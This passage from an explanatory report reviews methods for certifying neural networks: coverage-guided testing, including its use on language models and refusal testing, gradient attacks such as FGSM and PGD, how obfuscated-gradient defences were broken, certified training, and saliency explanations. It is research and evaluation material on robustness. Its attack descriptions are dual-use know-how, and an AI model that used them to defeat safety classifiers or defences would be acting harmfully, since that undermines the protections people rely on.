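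The first two terms push the chosen network to disagree with the rest, and the third pushes the unit to switch on. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims. The method treats disagreement as a sign of error, so nobody has to label the new input, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share.

A fuzzer randomly alters an existing input, for example by blurring a picture or adding fog, and runs the network on the result. If coverage rises, it keeps the new input and alters it further. DeepHunter, one of the fuzzers in the survey, limits how many pixels may change and by how much, so that the correct label should stay the same.

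Concolic testing combines concrete runs with symbolic analysis. The tool runs the network on an input, lists the units that are still off, and picks the one closest to switching on, so a unit with a total of −1 ranks ahead of one with −100. It then uses a solver to find the nearest input that switches this unit on without changing which units are on or off in earlier layers. Fixing that pattern makes the earlier layers linear, so for some distance measures this is a linear programming problem.

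In the toy network, suppose the tool starts from (0, 1) and picks the middle unit of the second hidden layer, whose total is −2. With the first layer's pattern fixed, this total equals 17x₁ − 2x₂. The nearest inputs that make it positive, by L-infinity, lie just beyond (2/19, 17/19), so the solver might return (0.106, 0.894). The unit is now on, but y₁ is about 5.77 and y₂ about 3.59, so the label is still 1. The test passes and the tool moves on to another unit, even though the label changes at inputs less than 0.01 away.

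Safety coverage would not help either, because it requires only one test per activation pattern, and (0.106, 0.894) and (0.2, 0.8) have the same pattern. Tests amount to a proof only when they are close enough together for a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the output can change between them, as with the grid of 25 squares described earlier. Huang and colleagues make this point about the method behind safety coverage, which becomes an exhaustive search when its boxes are small enough.

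Concolic testing is good at raising coverage. According to Huang's slides, it reaches about 97% to 98% on a network for handwritten digits, compared with 80.5% to 82.5% for DeepXplore. This makes it a better way to test only if coverage is related to faults.

### Does coverage track faults?

The survey is less confident about this in its chapter on future challenges than in its introduction. There, Huang and colleagues call for "a careful validation" of coverage testing and write that coverage based on neurons "does not examine the actual functionality of DNNs". Since a single neuron rarely determines anything alone, they suggest using groups of neurons as the basic element. Yet their testing chapter repeats, without objection, a proposal to assign these coverage criteria to the car industry's safety levels, much as engineers already do with statement coverage and MC/DC.

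The early evidence for coverage testing was that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. Li and others objected in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse. The faults found in earlier experiments therefore probably came from the search for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage. The objection is serious because the developers of several criteria had used standard attacks to generate their tests, and these attacks find faults whether or not anyone measures coverage.

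Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more units, which raises neuron coverage. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. Their eight networks recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car, and had between 478 and 563,210 units. They then measured how coverage related to three qualities of a test suite, with 64 results for each:

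| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the labels | 3 | 21 |

These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about its value as a measure of existing tests. In this experiment, coverage competed with the attack's own aim, so some loss of success was to be expected. The experiment also counted only successful attacks as defects, which leaves out mistakes on ordinary inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They also cite research that found little correlation between code coverage and defect detection in ordinary software, so code coverage, which inspired neuron coverage, may also be weaker than its reputation.

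Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists 19 empirical studies published between 2019 and May 2025. In one, Yan and others compared DeepHunter with a standard gradient attack. Yang and others repeated the comparison with more datasets and networks in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The attack was better at finding errors, and networks did not improve as coverage rose. Retraining a network on the inputs from one method also did not remove the errors the other method found.

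Dong and others compared coverage with estimates of robustness, including the Lipschitz constant, and found limited correlation (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). Youcheng Sun, who wrote the main survey with Huang, later took part in a comparison of structural criteria, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). It found many of them insensitive both to the variety of a test suite and to its ability to detect defects. This finding is notable because Sun had helped to invent one of the criteria, sign-sign coverage.

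Surprise coverage has done somewhat better. A larger test suite usually has higher coverage whatever it contains, so a 2024 study by Yan and others compared suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples, but coverage based on the outputs of individual units did not. Wang and others also found that surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than the neuron-based criteria did. These are correlations, though, and neither study provides a coverage level at which a tester could safely stop.

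Better criteria of this kind might not solve the problem either. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage shows that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. That may only mean that the tests share the training data's biases. Suppose a driving network's training data contained no snow, and the network has no unit that responds to it. Tests without snow could still reach full coverage, and no inactive unit would alert the engineers to the gap.

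### Language models

Ren and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on language models, applying seven coverage criteria to transformer-based models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. One copy contained adversarial examples, in which a small change altered the model's answer, such as "medicwne" for "medicine" in a question. The other contained similar small changes, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the answer the same.

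Across all the criteria and types of model, adversarial examples raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless changes did, so most of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind. Adding adversarial examples from one attack to the original texts raised Llama-2's boundary coverage from 45% to 67.5%. On average over the models of Llama-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with adversarial examples and by 21.6 with harmless changes. Several of the differences were statistically significant, but differences this small are of little use to a tester.

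Ren and colleagues did not include sign-sign coverage, the criterion closest to the one in aviation, in the experiment, partly because it requires so much computation. It compares tests in pairs, so 5,000 tests produce about 25 million ordered pairs, and the work for each pair grows with the square of the number of units. The experiment did include a criterion meant to capture how units affect one another, but it separated errors from harmless changes only slightly.

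One response is to focus coverage on internal activity related to safety. *RACC* (2026) proposes criteria for testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests. They measure which safety-related concepts, and combinations of them, the test prompts activate inside the model. Harmless prompts should add nothing to the score, and prompts that trigger harmful behaviour should count most. This is much closer to what a safety tester wants to know. But the score depends on how well the method extracts the concepts, and full coverage of a set of concepts can't reveal a danger that the set omits.

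### What coverage is still good for

Low coverage may be more informative than high coverage. In a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues, neuron coverage and multisection coverage rose as the tests included more classes, especially when the tests started with few. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets made by slightly altering a few texts. For classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases, and in 30 of 33 when they varied the balance between classes instead. A tester could use unusually low coverage as a warning that a test suite is too narrow, although counting the classes directly is easier when the labels are known.

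Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute this way of judging a criterion. They argue that coverage and diversity differ, so a more varied test suite need not have higher coverage. Their criticism is directed at neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and others proposed in 2023. NLC measures how widely the values in each layer vary and how they vary together, which avoids arbitrary thresholds and accounts for relations between units.

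Kim and colleagues show a drawback of this design with a single unit. If two tests give it the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger suite has lower coverage. Yuan and others had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so it can't be used to tell when testing is complete. Two members of the group, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to develop a rival measure, surprise coverage, but readers can check the arithmetic in the single-unit example themselves.

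Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide test generation, which only requires comparing how promising inputs look. The benefit seems to be small, at least for language models. Ren and colleagues report that guidance from criteria based on single units increased the number of adversarial examples, by 4.56% according to their abstract and 3.35% according to their introduction. Guided tools can also generate bad tests. Riccio and others found that generators often changed an input so much that its original label was no longer correct, so a different answer from the network would not be an error.

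When labelling is expensive, coverage can also help decide which inputs people should label first, as can simpler scores based on the network's own uncertainty. Weiss and others found that one such score, DeepGini, was better overall than coverage, judged on speed, how early errors appeared in the ranking, and how much retraining on the chosen inputs helped. Ma and others also found that uncertainty scores did better. But Wang and others found that one version of surprise coverage was better than both uncertainty scores and neuron-based criteria at ranking errors on familiar kinds of input. A manufacturer can try both approaches on its own data, since a poor ranking wastes labelling effort but doesn't create a false assurance of safety.

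Mutation testing is another way to assess a test suite. Engineers deliberately damage a network, for instance by deleting units or changing weights, and check whether the test suite detects the damage. Jahangirova and others found this more sensitive to a suite's ability to detect errors than neuron coverage or surprise. Researchers have also developed criteria tied more closely to how a network reaches its decisions, as the survey recommended. One of these, *NPC* (2022), covers paths of units that represent the network's decision logic. Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it relies on tracing each output back through the layers, which they consider often impractical in testing.

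The criterion in the survey that most resembles ordinary engineering practice can be applied without looking inside the network. Chih-Hong Cheng and others proposed that engineers list the conditions of use, such as the weather, the type of landscape and whether something partly hides a pedestrian. The tests must then include enough examples of every combination of, say, two conditions. With ten yes-or-no conditions there are 1,024 full combinations, but only 180 combinations of two, and each test covers 45 of those. Gaps are easy to understand. If no test shows a partly hidden pedestrian in the rain, the engineers know which pictures to collect. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, also argue for combining structural criteria with ones that don't depend on the network's structure.

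## What do attacks and defences add to a certificate?

Many of the testing tools above find failures with methods borrowed from adversarial attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that an attacker needs only one way past a defence to refute it, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. An authority can therefore use attacks to reject a claim of robustness, but not to establish one.

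### How attacks search

Most attacks use slopes. During training, a formula called the loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct label, and the trainer calculates how the loss responds to each weight. An attacker makes the same calculation for each number in the input. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014, then changes every input number by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

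x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ loss is the list of slopes, and "sign" keeps only whether each one is positive or negative.

For the toy network, let the loss be the wrong label's output minus the right label's. At (0, 1) this is y₂ − y₁, which rises with x₁ and falls with x₂. With ε = 0.12, the step leads to (0.12, 0.88), where the label changes. For this input the method changes the label at every radius above the true safe radius of 29/253, so it does as well as an exact verifier.

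The attack can fail at other inputs. The input (0.5, 0.4) has label 2, so the loss is now y₁ − y₂, and a small decrease in either coordinate raises it. With ε = 0.45, the attack moves to (0.05, 0), because x₂ can't go below 0. The label there is still 2, but the point (0.05, 0.85) is in the same ball and has label 1. The attack moved away from that point because it followed the slopes at the starting input.

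Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

new δ = proj( δ + α × sign(∇ loss) )

where δ is the total change so far, α is the step size, and "proj" brings the change back inside the ball if it has left. Starting from (0.5, 0.4) itself, small steps end at (0.05, 0) again. But PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and about 42% of those points lead to a counterexample, because the slope for x₂ reverses once x₂ exceeds x₁. Ten random starts would all fail less than 1% of the time. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, nobody can work out this percentage, so nobody knows how many failed starts should count as reassuring.

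The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

‖v‖ₚ + c × F(x + v)

where v is the change, ‖v‖ₚ is its size, F is a function that is negative when the network is fooled, and c sets the balance between the two aims. Huang and colleagues write that it finds much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, especially by L2. The result is an upper limit on the maximum safe radius, whereas a verifier's proof gives a lower limit.

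Some attacks in the survey fall outside the usual perturbation ball. Logan Engstrom and others made a good classifier label a car as a dog by rotating the picture by at most 30 degrees and shifting it by at most three pixels. A certificate for small changes in brightness doesn't cover this, because a rotation changes many pixels by a lot. Other researchers found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most pictures. A certificate rules these out wherever it applies, provided the pattern fits inside the ball.

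### Training against attacks

Adversarial training uses attacks to improve the network. Aleksander Madry and others expressed it in 2017 as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over δ in the ball of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part looks for the most harmful change to each training picture x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that even this change does little harm. (Huang and colleagues give this formula correctly. The one before it, which they present as the basic idea of adversarial training, contains no perturbation and is simply the formula for ordinary training.)

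Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with PGD. They commonly use ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much compute, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). PGD finds a harmful change, but not always the most harmful one, so the network may still be vulnerable to changes that were not used in training.

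### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed robustness, without a proof, against "white-box" attackers, who know the network's weights and how the defence works. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that the defence hid the slopes attackers use to find adversarial examples but did not remove the examples. Athalye and colleagues completely circumvented six of these seven defences and partly circumvented the other.

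A simple defence of this kind would round each of the toy network's inputs to the nearest tenth. Tiny changes to the input then usually have no effect, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method fails at every radius. But the network still gives (0.2, 0.8) the wrong label. Rounding raises the safe radius of (0, 1) from about 0.115 to 0.15, which is far less than one would infer from the failed attacks.

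Athalye and colleagues get past such a defence by running the network normally, with the rounding, but calculating the slopes as if the rounding weren't there. In the example, this restores the original slopes, and a step of 0.2 leads to (0.2, 0.8). They attack defences that make random changes by averaging the slopes over many random choices. When a long chain of calculations makes the slopes too large or too small to use, they rewrite the problem using other variables or replace the chain with a simpler approximation.

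| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the picture | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units, mostly weak ones | 0% |
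| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and border at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar generated one | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made against an earlier network | 15% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the papers used different images and distances. The first seven defences are the ones that hid their gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not push the last two below their claimed figures, although the claim for cascade training was only 16%.

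The original tests of these defences were often weak. The paper on stochastic activation pruning tried only single-step attacks. The paper on random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues later carried it out. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had seemed to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

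The survey by Huang and colleagues covers all nine defences. It also covers three other papers from the same conference that Athalye and colleagues had set aside, two because they offered proofs and one because it claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see inside the network. But the survey's May 2020 version doesn't cite Athalye and colleagues, and it generally repeats the developers' claims about each defence. For example, it reports that thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training can improve robustness, without mentioning the later result.

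The survey does warn, in general terms, that attack and defence are in an arms race and that most defences against white-box attackers have proved vulnerable. One of its four examples is MagNet, which uses extra networks to detect or repair suspicious inputs. But the later description of MagNet doesn't repeat the warning, so a reader who looks up only that defence could easily miss it.

The speed of the field only partly explains this omission, since Athalye and colleagues published their results in February 2018, ten months before the survey's first version. The larger problem is that Huang and colleagues grouped the defences by how they work and summarised each from its own paper. That is reasonable for a verification algorithm, because a correct proof stays correct. But a defence that survived the attacks in its own paper may fail against stronger ones, so a reviewer also needs to check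 later attempts to break it. The omission does little harm to the survey's argument about certification, which already excludes defences without guarantees, but it could badly mislead an engineer choosing a defence.

### Better tests

Athalye and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defence should test it with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after learning exactly how the defence works. They also listed signs that a defence is merely hiding its slopes:

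- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that slope-based attacks miss.
- Attacks don't improve when the allowed change is much larger, or still fail when it is unlimited.

The rounded toy network shows the last of these signs, because an attack on it can fail even when the attacker may change the input without limit, and such an attack should always succeed. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding also contained a warning sign, since attacks copied from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

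In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, two of them versions of PGD, without any settings for the tester to choose. RobustBench, a public ranking from the same year, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. A standard test stops developers from choosing an attack that their defence happens to resist, but it can't be adapted to each new defence, so a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

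Small changes to the test also affect the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks because it was much less effective, used a quarter of the test images, and got results about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that checks for masked gradients before it attacks, then measures robustness under several distances. A network trained against L-infinity attacks may be weak against attacks measured by other distances.

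### Certified defences

In a certified defence, the trainer lowers an upper limit on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers only the loss under the attacks it finds:

loss under the attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from proved bounds

Convex relaxation, which some verifiers use, can give the upper limit by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The limit varies smoothly enough with the weights that ordinary training methods can reduce it. In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used this to train a classifier with a provable error rate below 5.8% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, when each pixel may change by up to 0.1. So for at least 94.2% of the test pictures, the network gave the correct label and provably kept it throughout the ball.

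Interval bound training uses the simpler interval method instead. The survey gives the version by Sven Gowal and others, which minimises

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss for the worst outputs the intervals allow)

The worst outputs combine the lowest possible value for the correct label with the highest possible value for every other label. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the data and being robust.

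In the toy network at radius 0.1, the intervals allow y₁ to be as low as 5.8 and y₂ as high as 6.2. The usual training loss for two labels is log(1 + e^(wrong output − right output)). It is 0.007 at (0, 1), 0.08 at the worst point in the ball, and 0.91 for the interval outputs. Training would reduce the last figure, for example by lowering the output weight of 12. With a weight of 6, y₂ could be at most 5.0, so the intervals would prove robustness. This change would make the network easier to verify without changing its outputs inside the ball, because the unit with that weight is off there.

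Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations usually gives worse results than training with intervals, apparently because tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise. The best recent methods for ReLU networks combine intervals with attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "teacher" network with adversarial training, then train a "student" network to match the teacher's answers even when the student's input is under attack. They add an interval term with a small weight to the student's loss. As they reduced that weight, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The combined loss is no longer a true upper limit on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks the finished student.

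Another approach is to build a network from layers that can't magnify a change, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network, as Brau and colleagues explain, and training only has to make the gap between the top two outputs large. Randomized smoothing, described earlier, provides a statistical guarantee instead.

### How robust networks are now, and what it costs

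Certified training on MNIST has improved considerably since 2018, when the provable error rate was 5.8%. The student network of Melis and colleagues is correct and certified on 98.53% of test images at radius 0.1, so its provable error rate is below 1.5%. Its ordinary accuracy is 99.25%.

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, is much harder. The usual test allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Madry's adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack in 2018. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reported 66.1%, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. The highest figure in Bunzel's comparison in *VanillaBench* (2026) is 75.28%, for a network published in 2024.

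Certified accuracy is far lower. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) reached 41.78% in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* by adding artificial images to the training data of a Lipschitz-bounded network. The best result in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, also from a Lipschitz-bounded network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this test.

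| CIFAR-10 network, changes up to 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% | Not given |
| Teacher of Melis and colleagues | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student of Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Altstidl and colleagues | 54.75% | Not given | 41.78% |

Together, attacks and certificates put upper and lower bounds on a network's robust accuracy, as the teacher and student show most clearly. AutoAttack shows that the teacher is robust on at most 41.99% of the pictures. The verifier spent 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten pictures and proved nothing about them, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero. The teacher's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere between zero and 41.99%, while the student's must lie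 between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher is clearly better on ordinary pictures and may well be more robust too, but an authority that wants proof could accept only the student's figures.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The average gap to similar designs was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. For about half the networks, Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison, but the exact matches show a similar pattern. He also points out that researchers who propose a robust network rarely report how accurate an ordinary one would have been, which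 makes the loss of accuracy easy to overlook.

Certified networks lose much more ordinary accuracy. Those in the table mislabel almost half of all unaltered pictures, so no manufacturer could sensibly put one in a car, however sound its certificates. Networks certified at smaller distances lose less accuracy. At 2/255, the student network of Melis and colleagues has 79.21% ordinary and 65.08% certified accuracy.

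There are also higher figures for L2 distance, but they cover smaller changes. Altstidl and colleagues certified 69.05% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L2 radius of 36/255. If all 3,072 numbers in a picture change equally, this radius allows each to change by only about two-thirds of one brightness step. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of parameters, but reports that scaling up further raised ordinary accuracy and lowered certified accuracy, which it attributes to the small dataset.

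Larger networks and more data probably won't be enough for adversarial training to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some changes had made the original label wrong. For example, people disagreed about whether one altered picture of a horse still showed a horse. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits, at a distance that researchers treat as standard. Bartoldson and colleagues add that researchers trying to protect language models have also questioned whether those models can be made robust.

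### Attacks as a check on certificates

Attacks can also expose faulty certificates, as in Jia and Rinard's work on rounding errors. Brau and colleagues describe a case involving GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks. While writing a certifier for such networks and proving its code correct, Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in GloRo's code. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though the network had many adversarial examples within that distance.

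Such errors can come from how a program estimates the Lipschitz constant. A common technique, the power method, approaches each layer's true value from below. If the program stops early, its estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Gram iteration, a newer technique, approaches the value from above, so stopping early gives a radius that is too small but still valid.

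## Can explanations support a certificate?

An explanation could help with certification if it showed an authority what a network bases its decisions on. For example, if a pedestrian detector relied on the pavement in the background, an authority would want to know before approving it. The explanation would have to describe the network accurately, but the survey's test of a good explanation doesn't check that.

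### What the survey counts as an explanation

Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation. An instance-wise explanation concerns one decision, and they define it as another representation of the input with no more numbers than the original. A model explanation is a simpler model that a person can follow, such as a decision tree, and that roughly matches the network's predictions. An information-flow explanation describes how information about the inputs and labels passes through the layers during training. In the survey's comparison of methods, 19 of the 29 entries concern single decisions.

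The definition of an instance-wise explanation excludes very little, since a method that simply handed back the original picture would meet it. The survey therefore adds a test of validity. An explanation e of the network's answer on input x is valid if

rating(x, e) > 1 − ε

where the rating, from 0 to 1, shows how good people consider the explanation, and ε is a small number.

The rating depends on the input and the explanation, but not on the network. People might give top marks to a picture with the pedestrian highlighted, even if the network had relied on the pavement. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the network computes. The survey's test can even penalise faithfulness, because people may find a faithful explanation of a badly trained network strange and rate it poorly.

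Huang and colleagues call such ratings "hard to approximate". No verifier can compute them, so the survey offers no provable guarantee for explanations. In their chapter on future challenges, they add that the field has no consistent definition of interpretability.

Two of the surveyed methods come closer to a guarantee. Marco Ribeiro and others proposed rules called "anchors". A rule is an anchor if the network gives the same label to nearly every input that satisfies it. In the toy network, "x₁ is at most 0.1 and x₂ is at least 0.9" is an anchor for the input (0, 1), because all such inputs have label 1. Lingyang Chu and others explain a decision by listing the exact conditions under which the activation pattern, and so the network's linear formula, stays the same. A large network can have thousands of these conditions.

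### How methods explain one decision

LIME, which Ribeiro and others published in 2016, approximates the network near one input. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple formula g, usually linear, that minimises

sum over copies x′ of π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original. For pictures, LIME works with patches rather than single pixels, and the penalty keeps the number of patches in the explanation small.

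Near (0, 1), the toy network's output for label 1 exceeds its output for label 2 by exactly 5x₂ − 20x₁. If LIME used only copies from that region and no penalty, it would return the weights −20 and 5. Further away, the middle unit of the second hidden layer switches on and the difference becomes 29x₂ − 224x₁. The user sets the width of LIME's neighbourhood, and a wider one would give weights that mix the two formulas.

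SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the input's features. The method gives feature i the value

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. To compute f(S), the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline. (The survey's version of this formula, Equation 48, attaches the weights to sets that already include feature i. For the full set this calls for the factorial of −1, which doesn't exist.)

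With two features, both weights are ½. Suppose we want to know why the toy network assigns label 2 to the input (0.2, 0.8). Let f be y₂ − y₁, label 2's lead over label 1, and let the baseline be (0, 0).

| Features with their actual values | Input | Lead of label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (0.2, 0) | 30.4 |
| x₂ only | (0, 0.8) | −4 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.8) | 21.6 |

φ₁ = ½ × (30.4 − 0) + ½ × (21.6 + 4) = 28

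φ₂ = ½ × (−4 − 0) + ½ × (21.6 − 30.4) = −6.4

The values add up to 21.6, the lead to be explained. According to this explanation, x₁ moved the network's output towards label 2 and x₂ moved it away.

With the baseline (0, 1) instead, x₁ gets 23.2 and x₂ gets 3.4, so x₂ now appears to favour label 2. Both results are calculated correctly, since x₂ is above the baseline value of 0 and below that of 1. But a reader who sees only the scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

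Integrated gradients averages the output's slope with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, it gives 44.8 for x₁ and −23.2 for x₂, which also add up to 21.6. The survey reports proofs that integrated gradients and SHAP are each the only method with certain desirable properties. Both claims can be correct because the lists of properties differ, but the proofs don't establish whether 28 or 44.8 better describes x₁'s role.

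Grad-CAM works on networks with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and calculates how strongly each map affects the score of a label, averaged over the whole map. It then highlights each location by

ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where Aₖ is the map's value at that location and αₖ is the average slope. If two maps have slopes of 0.5 and −0.2 and values of 4 and 5 at some location, the highlight there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.

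Been Kim and others wanted explanations in terms of human concepts, such as stripes, rather than pixels. In their method, TCAV, the user supplies pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by the values they produce in one layer, which gives a direction in that layer called a concept activation vector. TCAV then calculates the share of pictures of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction raises the class's score. A result of 90% means that a small step towards stripes raises the "zebra" score for nine out of ten zebra pictures, but it doesn't measure how much the score rises.

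### The dispute over information flow

The survey's information-flow explanations start from the information bottleneck, a theory by Naftali Tishby and others. In this theory, a good layer T keeps what the input X reveals about the label Y and discards the rest. It minimises

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that training has two phases. Layers first gain information about both inputs and labels, then lose information about the inputs, and this compression is what lets the network cope with new data.

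Several groups objected that I(X; T) can't fall in an ordinary network. Such a network always produces the same values from the same input, so I(X; T) is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. Ziv Goldfeld and others pointed out that the published curves measured rounded values. Some critics proposed adding noise to make the quantity meaningful. The survey leaves the question open. Even a settled answer would be about training in general, so it would be of little use to an authority examining one finished product.

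### Testing explanations by destroying the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether methods that explain a network's output by highlighting parts of a picture depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and working down. Inception v3, which classifies photographs, took 17 steps. They compared the highlighting before and after each step using several measures of similarity, since an explanation that hardly changes can't reveal much about the weights.

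In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation is the same whether the network was trained on random or correct diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

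| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain slopes | Highlighting changed |
| Grad-CAM | Highlighting changed |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost |
| Guided Backprop | No real change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No real change |

Guided Backprop calculates slopes but sets negative ones to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's result by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People might well rate such a picture highly, since the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so it could pass the survey's test of validity.

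The survey describes Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM without such a warning. Adebayo and colleagues published their paper two months before the survey's first version, but the May 2020 version still doesn't cite it.

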